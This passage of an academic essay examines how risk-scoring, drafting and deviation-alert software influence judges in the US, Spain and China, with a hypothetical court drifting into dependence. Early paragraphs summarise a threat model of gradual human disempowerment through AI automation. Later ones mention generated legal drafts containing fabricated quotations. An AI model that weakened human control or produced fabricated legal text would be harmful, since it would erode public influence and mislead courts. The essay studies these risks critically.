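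Danaher replies that legitimacy also depends on the procedure, and that people cannot properly take part in a procedure they do not understand. Some systems rely on factors too complex to explain in human language. An official who makes the final decision when using such a system may still be poorly equipped to question its answer. This partly supports premise 2, that judges follow the tools, but Danaher's argument mainly supports premise 5, that the loss matters. He also concludes that resisting algocracy would be morally undesirable, because it would mean giving up real benefits, and that a satisfactory way of living with it is hard to find.

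In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues explain how the public could lose influence even if every law protecting it stayed in force. They argue that states serve people partly because voters can force them to, and partly because states need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. They compare this with rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue. Because these states depend less on taxes from their citizens, they have less need to listen to them. If AI did most of the work, other states might become more like rentier states.

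Taxes are a poor measure of what courts contribute, but Kulveit and colleagues also observe that the state needs people to interpret and enforce its laws, and that these people use discretion. A government that wants to imprison its critics needs judges willing to convict them. If a few officials could run the courts with software, the government would need far fewer people to cooperate. This supports premise 5 by explaining why citizens who never enter a court have a stake in who decides cases. It also bears on premise 4, since people with less influence would find it harder to demand that the state withdraw the tools. However, Kulveit and colleagues focus on the economy, culture and the state, and discuss automation of the legal system only briefly, as a future possibility.

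### From a backlog to dependence

These theories describe pressures but not how a particular court would become dependent. Suppose a court has 20 judges and receives 12,000 cases a year. Half the cases are routine, such as disputes over small loans, and take a judge two hours each. The other half take four hours each. Each judge spends 1,650 hours a year on cases, enough to decide 550. The court therefore decides 11,000 cases a year, and its backlog grows by 1,000.

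The backlog leads the court to adopt software only if nobody deals with the backlog in another way. Two more judges would stop it growing. A government could also send small claims to mediation or simplify the procedure. Software is the likely choice where judges are expensive or scarce and a supplier offers a cheap pilot.

The court buys a drafting tool for the routine cases, which now take one hour each. Each judge can decide 660 cases a year, so the court decides 13,200 and the backlog begins to shrink. This is harmless only if someone can recognise which cases are routine before anyone has read them closely. A claim for a small unpaid loan, for example, may turn out to involve a forged signature. One safeguard would be to let either party move a case out of the routine track.

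Next, the court's managers start to expect 660 cases from every judge. This can happen only if they set the targets and value output above other uses of the saved time. Taylor's best-known experiment shows how a higher pace becomes normal. He raised the amount of iron that a labourer loaded in a day from 12½ tons to about 47 and paid him about 60% more. According to Braverman, employers who adopted such methods later cut the extra pay but kept the pace. The court could instead set the target at 600 cases, which would stop the backlog from growing and leave each judge four and a half hours for every difficult case, though the existing backlog would remain.

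Suppose the court keeps the higher target and clears its backlog. The finance ministry sees that the court can decide 13,200 cases but receives only 12,000, so it leaves two posts empty when judges retire. The court also hires fewer clerks, because software now does their drafting. Kulveit and colleagues describe a related effect, "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop developing skills they expect machines to take over. A law student might put less effort into learning to draft before any court near her has bought the tool. A statute could fix the number of judges, and a court could keep some posts just for training. But where judges come from private practice, they learn much of their work in law firms, and courts don't control how those firms use software.

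As fewer people learn to do the work themselves, fewer will be able to check the tool. This assumes that checking a draft takes skills people gain by writing drafts, which needs to be tested. The change would be slow. If judges serve for 25 years, retire at an even rate and are always replaced, 40% of the bench will have joined within ten years of the tool's arrival. Colleagues might hardly notice the decline, but they would also have years to correct it, for example by having every judge decide some cases without the tool. Lawyers can also help, because the losing side has a strong reason to look for mistakes. That protection is weak for people without a lawyer, and it weakens further if the lawyers use the same software.

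Finally, the court extends the tool to harder cases. Its 18 remaining judges can decide 11,880 cases a year, so the backlog is growing again, by 120 cases a year. The tool's record looks good, partly because fewer people can spot its errors. A deviation alert could make this worse. If many of the earlier rulings began as software drafts, the alert compares new drafts with the output of similar software and shows that they agree. Kulveit and colleagues describe a comparable loop in culture, where the output of AI systems becomes training data for later ones. An outside body could break the court's loop by having judges decide a sample of cases without software and comparing the results.

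### The charge of determinism

Critics describe theories like Ellul's as technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. They object that institutions often refuse a tool, or accept it and change how people use it. Warning people would also be pointless if, as Ellul claims, they literally no longer choose.

In *The Technological Society*, Ellul praises the ancient Greeks for deliberately limiting technical activity out of respect for self-control, which is evidence against the strongest reading of his theory. Winner insists that nobody in this tradition thinks the car drives itself. He says people remain at the wheel, but their relation to the car is not what they imagine. Weber observed that England was the slowest country to adopt bureaucracy, because government by notables worked well there in its own way. He also pointed out that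 legislators require judges in some areas to consider the individual case, and he denied that being indispensable makes a group powerful, since slaves were indispensable to slave economies but were not powerful.

People could also interrupt the sequence in the court example at any of its five transitions: from backlog to adoption, then to higher targets, fewer staff, weaker checking and wider adoption. If each step had an 80% chance of leading to the next, the whole sequence would happen in about a third of courts with a backlog. At 50%, it would happen in about 3%. These percentages are illustrative, but a chain of individually plausible steps can easily seem more probable than it is.

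Defenders of the theory can reply that the people able to stop the process are under pressure too. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing workers to use their money to influence politics and public opinion. In a court system, the same finance ministry may decide on the software, the number of judges and the training budget, so a tight budget could increase dependence through several of these decisions at once.

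*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues and examines a similar one. It finds that such accounts assume technology will keep progressing without interruption. A court could become dependent with much less progress than that. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, a tool that can already draft acceptable rulings on small loans could still change how many clerks the court hires.

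### Braverman's critics

Another objection to Braverman's theory is that work has not generally become less skilled. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) recalls that many sociologists of labour dismissed the book, and that some critics accused him of nostalgia for craft work, a charge he had answered in his introduction. Later research on labour found both falling and rising skill, and Vallor accepts this finding. Machines made machinists' knowledge less valuable but created demand for new skills in engineering and office work.

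How much skill workers can lose depends on how much their work required to begin with. Taylor's iron loaders decided little beyond when to lift and when to rest, so he had little skill to remove, whereas his machinists had a great deal to lose. Judges resemble the machinists in this respect. Averages across the economy may also hide who gains and who loses. If software engineers become expert in modelling criminal sentences while judges become worse at choosing them, total skill may rise, but that would not help a defendant whose judge cannot tell that the model is wrong.

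The critics' findings show that automation does not necessarily erode skill. A judge who spends less time on small loans may spend more on contested testimony and become better at assessing it. She may also learn to test software, a skill that few judges needed before. Vallor doubts that this will happen by itself, because market and cultural forces do not currently favour it. Her later work, *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, adds that AI may break the historical pattern in which automation eventually opened new fields for human expertise. This is a forecast, and that pattern is a reason to be cautious about it.

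### Are judges as exposed as factory workers?

Judges are much better protected than factory workers in several respects, so Braverman's theory applies to them less directly. Taylor could dismiss a machinist who ignored the slide rule, but many judges have tenure, and in Weber's Germany a judge was much harder to remove than an army officer or an administrator. No competitor can drive a slow court out of business, although some commercial parties can take their disputes to private arbitration. Judges also often have a say in their own procedure, and can insist on hearing a witness in person or refuse to use software in sentencing decisions.

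But tenure protects a judge's job without entitling her to a smaller caseload or more clerks. Her clerks and trainees usually have no comparable protection. Tenure also protects judges less where they depend on their superiors for promotion. A Chinese judge whose deviation alerts go to the president of her court has a reason to avoid triggering them, even if nobody threatens to dismiss her.

Judges are also more exposed than machinists because they write their reasons down, and many courts publish them. Taylor needed decades of experiments to find out what skilled workers knew, because they kept much of that knowledge in their heads and hands. Anyone with enough computing power can collect judges' published reasons and train a model on them without any judge's help. These texts don't capture some parts of the work, such as the impression a witness makes, but they give a software company a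 large share of the profession's knowledge to start with.

The system may also belong to someone outside the court, since courts often rent their software. Taylor's employers, by contrast, owned the results of his tests. Weber warned that a bureaucracy will readily work for anyone who gains control of it, and gave the example of an occupying army, which only has to replace the top officials. A court that relies on one supplier faces a milder version of this problem if another company buys the supplier.

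Tenure doesn't protect judges from becoming dependent on a tool they want to use. Frederick Taylor got a labourer to give up his own pace by offering him higher pay and having a man with a watch stand over him all day. A judge with forty files on her desk may accept the tool's draft without any pressure from her superiors, because it lets her go home on time.

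## How far judges follow a tool they are free to ignore

A judge who accepts the software's draft so that she can get home has followed the tool, but she might have written the same ruling herself. A test of premise 2, that judges follow the tools, therefore needs a measure that leaves out rulings that would have been the same without the tool.

### Measuring influence

A tool's influence is the share of decisions that match its recommendation when judges see it, minus the share that would have matched if they had not. Suppose a tool recommends release or detention in 100 bail cases. Judges who see its advice make the recommended decision in 90 cases, and would have made it in 85 without the advice. The tool's influence is 90% − 85% = 5 percentage points. Nearly all of the 90% agreement would have existed without the tool, so that figure overstates how far judges follow it.

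Five points is still a fair amount, because judges would have disagreed with the tool in only 15 cases out of 100, and it removed a third of those disagreements. If judges follow another tool in half of all cases but would have matched it in only 30% without seeing it, its influence is 20 points, four times as much. Someone who looked only at override rates would wrongly conclude that the first tool had more influence.

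The measure is a net figure, so it can understate how many decisions a tool changes. If, out of 100 decisions, a recommendation brings eight into line and prompts judges to depart from it in three others, the measured influence is five points. The measure also doesn't show whether judges weighed the evidence themselves. A judge might stop weighing it and adopt the tool's answer in 90 out of 100 cases, when she would have reached the same answer unaided in 85 of them. The tool's measured influence is then five points, although she deferred to it 90 times. Low influence is therefore good evidence that few outcomes depend on the tool, but much weaker evidence that judges are still weighing the evidence themselves.

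It is hard to measure how often judges would have made the same decision without the tool's recommendation. Researchers can run experiments, compare courts that adopt a tool at different times, or compare defendants whose scores fall just above or below the point at which the recommendation changes.

### Risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk assessment tools in criminal courts. They conclude that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence does not suggest judges rely on them too much. They searched selectively, mainly for studies in English from 2010 to 2025, and nearly all the strong studies come from the United States. They also left out software that retrieves cases or generates documents, so their conclusion covers only one of the four kinds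 of tool that courts use.

Viljoen and colleagues (2019) report one result in their review that looks more than modest. Across 22 observational studies, the odds of incarceration with a risk tool were 0.63 times the odds without one. In a court that would otherwise jail 50 of every 100 defendants, that would mean jailing about 39. But they found a serious risk of bias in more than half of the studies and considered the evidence weak overall. A county that buys a risk tool may already have decided to jail fewer people, and a simple before-and-after comparison would count the effects of that decision as effects of the tool.

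In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision by law, though judges could still reject the tool's advice. Megan Stevenson, an American criminal justice researcher, traced the law's effects using data on more than a million criminal cases. Her study, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), reports a significant change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in the number of defendants released before trial. Bail decisions can change more than releases do because a judge may drop a cash bail that the defendant would have paid anyway. Failures to appear and pretrial crime also rose, and racial disparities stayed the same.

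The changes in Kentucky then wore off as judges returned to their habits from before the law. A tool's measured influence would also fall if judges learned its rule so well that they applied it unprompted, because they would agree with the tool whether or not they saw it. That would be more worrying, but it doesn't fit the return to old habits in Kentucky. Zhang warned of a gradual loss, but at least in this case the tool's effect faded instead.

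Some of the tool's effect on Kentucky's judges probably came from the advice attached to the score rather than from the score itself. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied the state's bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, a period when the recommendations judges received changed but the predictions did not. Albright found that a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient bail decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. If judges would otherwise have been lenient in 30 of 100 such cases, the recommendation would raise that to between 39 and 42, an increase of 9 to 12 percentage points. An effect of this size in close cases is compatible with a small effect across the state, since many bail decisions are not close.

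Virginia introduced risk assessment into sentencing in the early 2000s. One tool scored people convicted of nonviolent felonies and recommended diverting those with low scores from prison or jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the cutoff for diversion with defendants just above it. A difference of a point or so in the score is weak evidence of how dangerous someone is, so the two groups should have received similar sentences without the tool. But those just below the cutoff were six percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

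Judges diverted fewer than half of the people for whom the tool recommended diversion. Even so, its influence near the cutoff was six points, slightly more than that of the imaginary tool with 90% agreement. The comparison is rough because Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who got a diversion recommendation with defendants who did not, whereas the definition of influence compares advice with no advice. Their result also applies only to defendants near the cutoff. The tool might have had less influence on the sentences of defendants with very low scores, whom most judges would have kept out of prison anyway.

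Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants covered by the tool with defendants who were not, before and after it was introduced, and found that it had no net effect on incarceration for nonviolent offenders. Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, but these changes cancelled out, so they would not have shown up in statewide totals. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. As in Kentucky, judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

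Judges also consistently departed from the tool when sentencing young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. Simulations by Stevenson and Doleac suggest that full compliance would have raised the probability of incarceration for young defendants by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but the actual rise was 4 points. In the version they published in 2024, they interpret such systematic departures as a sign that judges had objectives other than the one the tool was designed for. For example, a judge might accept the tool's prediction about a nineteen-year-old but reject its recommendation because she thinks he is less culpable than a forty-year-old.

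### The trial in Dane County

A randomised trial is the best way to measure a tool's influence on judges, and the first one in a working court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores defendants before trial by adding up points for nine factors. Judges chose between releasing a defendant on a signature, setting a small cash bail or setting a large one. They saw the PSA's output in some cases but not in others. Imai and colleagues published an analysis in 2023, and Ben-Michael and colleagues published another in 2025.

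According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges who received the PSA's recommendations followed them 70% of the time. Their rates of false positives (being strict with someone who would not have reoffended) and false negatives (being lenient with someone who does reoffend) did not differ significantly from those of the control group. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi infer that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice.

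That inference is reasonable, but the PSA may have influenced judges more than the phrase "null result" suggests. Its influence is the difference between the 70% figure and how often judges in the control group would have matched it, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi do not give. If the control group's figure was 68%, the influence was 2 percentage points, and if it was 50%, the influence was 20. A tool can also change many decisions without changing the number of errors. If it led judges to avoid ten mistakes but make ten others, the total would stay the same, but twenty defendants would get a different decision.

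The trial covered 1,891 cases, and the main outcomes occurred in close to 30% of them. If about half of the cases were in each group, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to four percentage points between the groups. The trial therefore had a good chance of detecting a ten-point effect, but could have missed one of two or three points. In a court system that handles 100,000 such cases a year, a two-point effect would change the outcome for 2,000 people.

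### Good and bad overrides

Override rates are high in several of these studies, which counts against the idea that judges obey the tools. But high rates do not show that judges are using their judgement well, because a judge may override a tool either because she has noticed something it cannot take into account or because of a detail irrelevant to the risk.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied pretrial release in a court that assigned cases to judges at random, so differences in results between judges could not simply reflect different kinds of defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that some of the 62 judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. Angelova and colleagues then collected facts from case reports, such as aggravating circumstances, homelessness and the recommendation of a pretrial officer. Adding these facts to a model improved its predictions of the successful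 judges' decisions but worsened its predictions of the unsuccessful judges' decisions.

This suggests that the successful judges were using the extra information systematically. They were less likely to release defendants when the case involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The unsuccessful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address is a weak predictor of whether someone will miss court or be rearrested. The sample of judges is small, so these patterns are only suggestive, but they illustrate how judges can improve on a score by focusing on the relevant facts in a file and ignoring those that merely stand out.

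When judges in Virginia overrode the tool, they were also more likely to be lenient with white defendants who had high scores than with black defendants who had the same scores, which is harder to defend than leniency towards the young. Judges who override the tool freely may therefore be thinking for themselves and still deciding badly. Stevenson and Doleac found that racial disparities increased in the group of courts where the tool seemed most influential, partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges treated black and white defendants with the same scores differently.

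### Spain's low override rates

Officials in Spain reportedly override two risk tools very rarely, far less often than judges in Virginia overrode theirs. RisCanvi scores the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, and VioGén scores the danger that victims of domestic violence face from their abusers. Critics of automation can fairly ask why a person is involved at all if she almost always accepts the tool's score.

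Without a comparison group, however, these rates do not show how much the tools influence decisions. People and tools may often agree because they rely on the same few facts. Dhami and Ayton (2001), whose experiment Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, gave judges bail cases to decide. For about three-quarters of the participants, the rule that best fitted their decisions used two factors. If a tool gives those factors a lot of weight, it will usually agree with such a judge before she has seen its score.

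An official can also disagree with a tool without overriding it. Some risk tools require a person to answer questions about matters such as the defendant's attitude or how serious a threat was. If the same person decides whether to accept the score, she can adjust her answers until the score looks right. The records will then show no override, although she has rejected the tool's first score. To detect this, researchers would need to know how often officials change their answers.

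The Spanish reports are also mainly about decision-makers other than judges. Police officers use VioGén, and prison staff carry out the RisCanvi assessments. These officials work in hierarchies and lack a judge's independence. So do US immigration officers, who almost never overrode their risk tool's recommendations to detain people. Low override rates among such officials are a reason to worry about automation in government, but they are weaker evidence about judges, at least where judges do not answer to a superior for their decisions.

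### Automation bias and anchoring in experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly outside the courts. In a typical experiment, researchers plant some wrong advice and see whether people catch it.

Experiments with risk scores have found less deference than this research might suggest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), people with algorithmic advice made more accurate predictions than people without it, but were much less accurate than the algorithm, so they did not simply copy its answers. However, these participants were lay people with no backlog of cases and no career at stake.

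The 7% may also understate how far advice would move people in a court. Someone who has already made a prediction has a reason to defend it when the advice arrives. If she sees the advice first, it can shape her initial view, and no one can observe a change of mind. This effect is called anchoring, and experiments have found it in professional judges as well as lay people. In one experiment listed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence. Those who rolled a higher number chose longer sentences, though they must have known that the number had nothing to do with the case.

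Court records show a similar effect. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied cases in which people had miscalculated the range recommended by sentencing guidelines. These errors changed the recommendation without changing anything about the crime. They found evidence consistent with anchoring, meaning that judges' sentences partly followed the recommendation even when it was miscalculated.

A dice roll can lengthen a sentence, yet risk scores have little effect on judges. One plausible reason is that a risk score does not specify a decision. The judge has to convert "moderate risk" into a bail amount or a number of months, and she can do so in whatever way suits her existing practice. The guidelines and the dice give her a number on the same scale as her answer. If this explanation is right, software that proposes a sentence of fourteen months should influence judges more than software that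 scores a defendant six out of ten, and Chinese systems that suggest sentences should affect judges more than the American studies imply.

Another reason is that the judge may already be following someone else. Ebbesen and Konečni (1975) found that judges who claimed to consider many factors when setting bail appeared to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. If a risk score has little influence on such a judge because she follows the prosecutor instead, that does not show she is independent. The score's influence might rise if the prosecutor began to use the same tool.

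### Blame, workload and the form of the advice

A judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime may see the case in the newspapers, but nobody will find out if she detains someone who would have committed no crime. Many of the judges Stevenson and Doleac interviewed said this imbalance skews decisions. A judge can defend a release by pointing to the tool's recommendation, and Albright found that judges in Kentucky responded to lenient recommendations in a way consistent with expecting less blame for mistakes.

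Virginia introduced a risk-scoring tool for sex offenders only to permit longer sentences for those at high risk. Defendants just above the relevant cutoff did receive sentences 34% longer than those just below it, but sentences for sex offenders as a whole became shorter after the tool arrived. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency they could not risk before. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after the offender featured in American political attack advertisements in the 1980s. They do not claim to have proved it, and the judges may instead have come to see these offenders as less dangerous.

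How much political cover a judge needs depends on how she keeps her job. In summarizing earlier work by Stevenson and Doleac on Kentucky, the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* attributes some of the resistance to release recommendations to the political selection and retention of judges. A judge facing election may not trust a score to protect her from an opponent's advertisement. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines how judges' concerns about legitimacy affect their use of scores in pretrial decisions, and notes that a score that misrepresents a defendant's risk can also damage the legitimacy of the official who used it.

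Fear of blame could also explain why police officers and prison staff rarely override their tools. Suppose an officer lowers the software's risk level for a woman's case, and her former partner then attacks her. An inquiry will look first at the officer's decision to depart from the software. If he had accepted the risk level, he could say that he followed the procedure, so agreeing with the tool is nearly always safer for him. A Virginia judge has less to fear from departing from a risk score, and Stevenson and Doleac doubt that risk assessment can carry out a reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for deviating. A Chinese judge whose deviation alerts go to the president of her court may face a risk closer to the officer's.

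Workload probably matters too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite Goddard and colleagues' (2012) review of research on automation bias, much of it about medical software, for the finding that people's responses to such tools vary with their workload and cognitive style. Checking advice takes time, so a judge with ten minutes for each file has a stronger reason to accept it than one with an hour. If this holds in court, the same tool could have little influence in a county with few cases and a great deal in a busy one, and an average across both would hide the difference. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi leave such differences between people and conditions to future research, so it is too early to say how strong the effect is.

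Courts have some control over how much a tool influences judges, because they decide how to display its advice. They can show a score alone or attach a recommendation to it, as Kentucky did. They can show it before the judge reads the file, when it is most likely to anchor her judgment, or after she has recorded a provisional view. None of these choices affects the tool's accuracy. The influence measured in a study therefore depends partly on how and when the advice was shown, and a court that uses the same formula but displays the advice differently should not expect the same result.

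### When the advice is a finished text

Judges may follow a drafted judgment more closely than they follow a risk score. A draft proposes an outcome in the court's own terms, so it can act as an anchor, and it also supplies reasons. Disagreeing with a draft takes more work too, because the judge has to rewrite it rather than just decide differently, as they could with a score.

The 2025 and 2026 literature on generated legal text contains more warnings than measurements. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) argues that persuasive, human-like output encourages lawyers and judges to rely on it too much. Language models prioritize fluency over factual accuracy, so their text may read equally well whether or not it is true. Readers often take clumsy writing as a sign that the author was careless about the substance, and generated text lacks that sign. The paper gives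 convincing reasons to expect judges to be less careful, but it does not establish by how much.

Gultekin-Várkonyi gives the example of Julien Xavier Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, who withdrew an entire opinion in late July 2025. The opinion contained fabricated quotations, misdescribed earlier rulings, attributed statements to the defendants that they had not made, and cited a case that apparently never existed. The incident shows that serious errors can get into a ruling in a court with trained staff. It does not show how often this happens, because unnoticed errors go unreported and careful judges who correct a bad draft before signing it are unlikely to make the news.

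Perhaps few American judges have had AI draft their reasons for them. In the December 2025 survey of federal judges, hardly any respondents used AI to draft documents filed in cases. The American evidence about judges' independence from risk scores therefore comes from a period when most judges had no experience of machine-written reasons. Zhuhai's judges, whose court has had a drafting platform since 2024, would be better subjects for a study of how judges respond to them.

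Language models could also weaken one of the best reasons for overriding a tool. The judges who did well in Angelova and colleagues' study seem to have done so because they used facts from the case reports that the algorithm did not have. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a language model could in principle use such unstructured material, for example clinical reports. A judge could then no longer assume that she had information the software lacked. She might be right to follow it more often, but she would also find it harder to tell when to override it.

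Researchers could measure the influence of drafts with the same subtraction that works for scores. They would give judges closed case files, some with a generated draft and some without, and plant in the drafts a few errors that a careful reading of the file would reveal. If 30% of the planted errors appeared in the rulings of judges who had the draft, and judges without it made the same errors 5% of the time, the draft's influence would be 25 percentage points in cases where following it does harm.

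## What happens when judges must justify disagreeing with the system

Judges in Kentucky and Virginia faced little penalty for ignoring risk scores, and they used the scores less over time. In some Chinese courts, judges who depart from the ruling the software predicts must explain why to the court's leaders. If institutions can make judges dependent on software, the effect should be visible in these courts. China's national "smart courts" programme has been moving every step of a case, from filing to archiving, onto digital platforms since 2016.

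### From the case file to the alert

Suppose a judge has to sentence a drunk driver who moved his car a few metres to let an ambulance past. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025), a survey of AI in Chinese criminal justice, several places are introducing software for drunk-driving cases. The judge selects factors such as the driver's blood alcohol level and the damage caused, and the software displays the average sentence in similar past cases. Suppose the average is four months, but the judge thinks two would be enough because the driver was making way for an ambulance, which is not a factor she can select in the software.

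Similar-case retrieval affects the judge first, because it shows her how similar cases are normally decided before she has settled on a view. Luo, who combined fieldwork with a study of court documents, reports that court authorities often decide internally what counts as a similar case, without a definition in law. The judge may not do the search herself. In *How "Case Law" Works in the Chinese Courts*, Yuan (2022) describes often doing it for judges as a student intern, in courts at three levels and in three cities. The judge's assistant usually reviewed the results thoroughly before passing them on. The judge then relies on both the software and an intern's judgment about which cases are similar.

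Next, a drafting tool fills in a template with the facts, the legal reasons and sometimes the verdict. If the template lists a confession, compensation and a clean record as reasons for leniency, the judge can select any that apply. The ambulance isn't on that list, so she has to write it in herself, if the platform allows it.

The platform of the Jiangsu High People's Court takes material from the case file, predicts a sentence and compares it with the judge's actual sentence to calculate a "deviance ratio". If the ratio exceeds a fixed threshold, the platform issues a deviation alert. Suppose it predicts four months and the ratio is the gap divided by the predicted sentence. A sentence of two months then gives a ratio of 50%, and three months gives 25%. If the threshold were 30%, the judge could avoid the alert by imposing three months instead of two.

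If she keeps to two months, she must justify the deviation to the court's leaders (its president, vice-presidents and division heads) before proceeding, according to Luo, who also found that some platforms propose a "correction" automatically. Leaders cannot simply rewrite her judgment. *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) describes national guidance from 2021 that lets them, in sensitive cases, attend the hearing, ask her to reconsider, or refer the case to a meeting of professional judges or to the adjudication committee, on which the court's leaders sit. Sensitive cases include those that may conflict with an earlier decision of the same court or a higher one, so departing from past rulings can itself bring a case under supervision.

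The driver may still get two months, but the judge has to justify that sentence, which she would not have to do if she gave him four. The Supreme People's Court's plan for 2021–2025, cited by Fan, aimed for its assistance systems to be at least 90% accurate. If a judge decides 160 cases a year and the prediction is wrong in 10% of them, she has 16 errors to correct. At an hour each, the explanations take about two working days. That is little time, so if judges give in to the alerts, they are probably more worried about what their superiors will think.

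### Must judges consult AI in every case?

Press reports in 2022 claimed that Chinese judges must consult AI in every case and explain in writing each time they reject its advice. The national rules on similar-case search required less. The Library of Congress' *China* (2020) reports that the Supreme People's Court's guidance of July 2020 makes a search compulsory only in certain cases. Wang Yan and Sun Muran, lawyers at the firm Han Kun, explain that a similar case shares the present case's basic facts, disputed issues and questions of law. Only the "guiding cases" published by the Supreme People's Court bind judges in practice, and other similar cases are used for reference. A duty to search for past rulings and follow a few of them is different from a duty to accept or rebut a program's recommendation.

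The press claim still has some basis. The 2020 guidance isn't technically law, but CMS's *PRC Supreme Court issues Guiding Opinion on using 'Precedents'* points out that such opinions normally bind Chinese courts in practice. An earlier, broader opinion from August 2017 instructed judges to search for all similar and related cases in their own court, using several online platforms, and to produce a report. Jiangsu's high court issued its own rules on compulsory search reports two weeks before the national guidance. A reporter who mistook the strictest of these rules for the national standard would have come close to the published claim.

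The Supreme People's Court's opinions of December 2022 contradict the claim. Under them, AI may not decide cases in place of judges, however far technology develops, and its results may serve only as a reference. Users may choose whether to accept its help and may stop using it at any time. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes the document as a policy guideline, not an enforceable regulation, so a judge who is denied this choice may have little recourse.

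The opinions also allow AI results to serve as a reference for "trial supervision and management", which is the work of court leaders. They list deviation alerts under judicial management, alongside tools against corruption, rather than under help for judges deciding cases. So although a judge may decline the software's draft, the opinions leave it unclear whether she can disregard an alert when her division head is using it.

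The duty to consult has since grown, though in a different form. In February 2024 the Supreme People's Court opened a database of selected rulings. According to a Chinese newspaper report on the launch, judges must search it when trying cases and refer to similar rulings. SLW's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation* adds that, under the procedures of May 2024, judges must rule in line with similar cases in the database. But the court vets these rulings, so a judge who searches them is consulting cases chosen by people, even if software helps her find them.

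The claim was wrong about the national rules, but the part about explaining each rejection is close to what Luo found in courts with deviation alerts.

### Working under constant supervision

One provincial high court described the change to Luo's field as a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Judges at a court in Jiangsu said their drafting platform offered "multiple-choice justice", with little room to add their own views before the judgment became final. Luo also reports that judges start from a recommended outcome and then look for precedents to support it. The ambulance would then matter only if the judge could find an earlier ruling that mentioned one. The "multiple-choice" remark comes from a single court, so it is evidence that a platform can be this restrictive, but not that most are.

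Fan explains how software could restrict judges even if it never issued an alert. Leaders used to see a case mainly when a judge asked them to approve something or when they reviewed her work afterwards. Now they share a platform with her and can look at a case at any stage without her knowing, while the system records what she has done. Fan compares this to the panopticon, a prison designed by Jeremy Bentham in which a guard in a central tower can watch any prisoner without the prisoner knowing.

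In what Chinese writers call "silent" management, the system intervenes only when a judge breaks a preset standard or seems likely to. Judges have good reason to learn these standards, because appraisals affect their rank, their bonuses and whether they keep a post that allows them to decide cases. Fan concludes that a self-interested judge does best to limit her own discretion and satisfy the formal standards, because this saves time, reduces the risk of blame and lets her close more cases. She may follow the software's prediction even though she believes it is wrong, in which case she isn't deferring to it in the strict sense.

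Fan's argument rests mainly on court policies and the French philosopher Michel Foucault's theory of surveillance, not on observation of judges at work. Some evidence suggests that supervision is patchier in practice. Jiangxi province's high court built a platform that flags sensitive cases, records what leaders do about them and checks for 41 "integrity risks" in how each case is handled. Papagianneas notes that the court complained in its own report that local courts made little use of the platform. However, in the same report, the court found that lower-court judges were reluctant to object on the platform when a higher court revised their rulings, and that higher-court judges disliked it when they did.

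### Shanghai's 206 system

The best-known figures come from Shanghai, where the "206" system supports police, prosecutors and judges in criminal cases. More than 400 officials advised about 300 staff of the technology company iFlytek on how to build it. The system was originally meant to prevent wrongful convictions by checking that each required piece of evidence was in the file, but it also learned from past cases to recommend sentences. Wu and Lin say in *When Algorithms Meet Justice* that it considers over 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven him.

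Using data from Shanghai's prosecutors, Wu and Lin report that cases handled with AI assistance took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support and 65.6% of the others. A judge who accepted an AI-supported recommendation was agreeing with a prosecutor who had used the software, and the judge may not have used it herself. The gap of 10.2 percentage points is therefore not a direct measure of the software's influence on judges.

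The gap could arise without the software influencing anyone. Suppose judges accept 80% of recommendations in simple cases and 50% in complicated ones, with or without AI. If 86% of the AI-supported cases and 52% of the other cases are simple, judges will accept 75.8% of recommendations in the first group and 65.6% in the second. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce Wu and Lin's figures. Simple cases also take less time, so the same difference could explain at least some of the 23%. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare cases of similar difficulty or assign the software to prosecutors at random.

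Even if the software caused the gap, judges might not have changed their behaviour. The system learns from past verdicts, so it can help a prosecutor guess what the judge would have decided anyway. For example, a prosecutor who would have asked for five years might ask for three because the software predicts three. If the judge already had three in mind, the recommendation will succeed because the prosecutor lowered it. Judges also rejected 24.2% of the AI-supported recommendations, which is evidence against automatic obedience.

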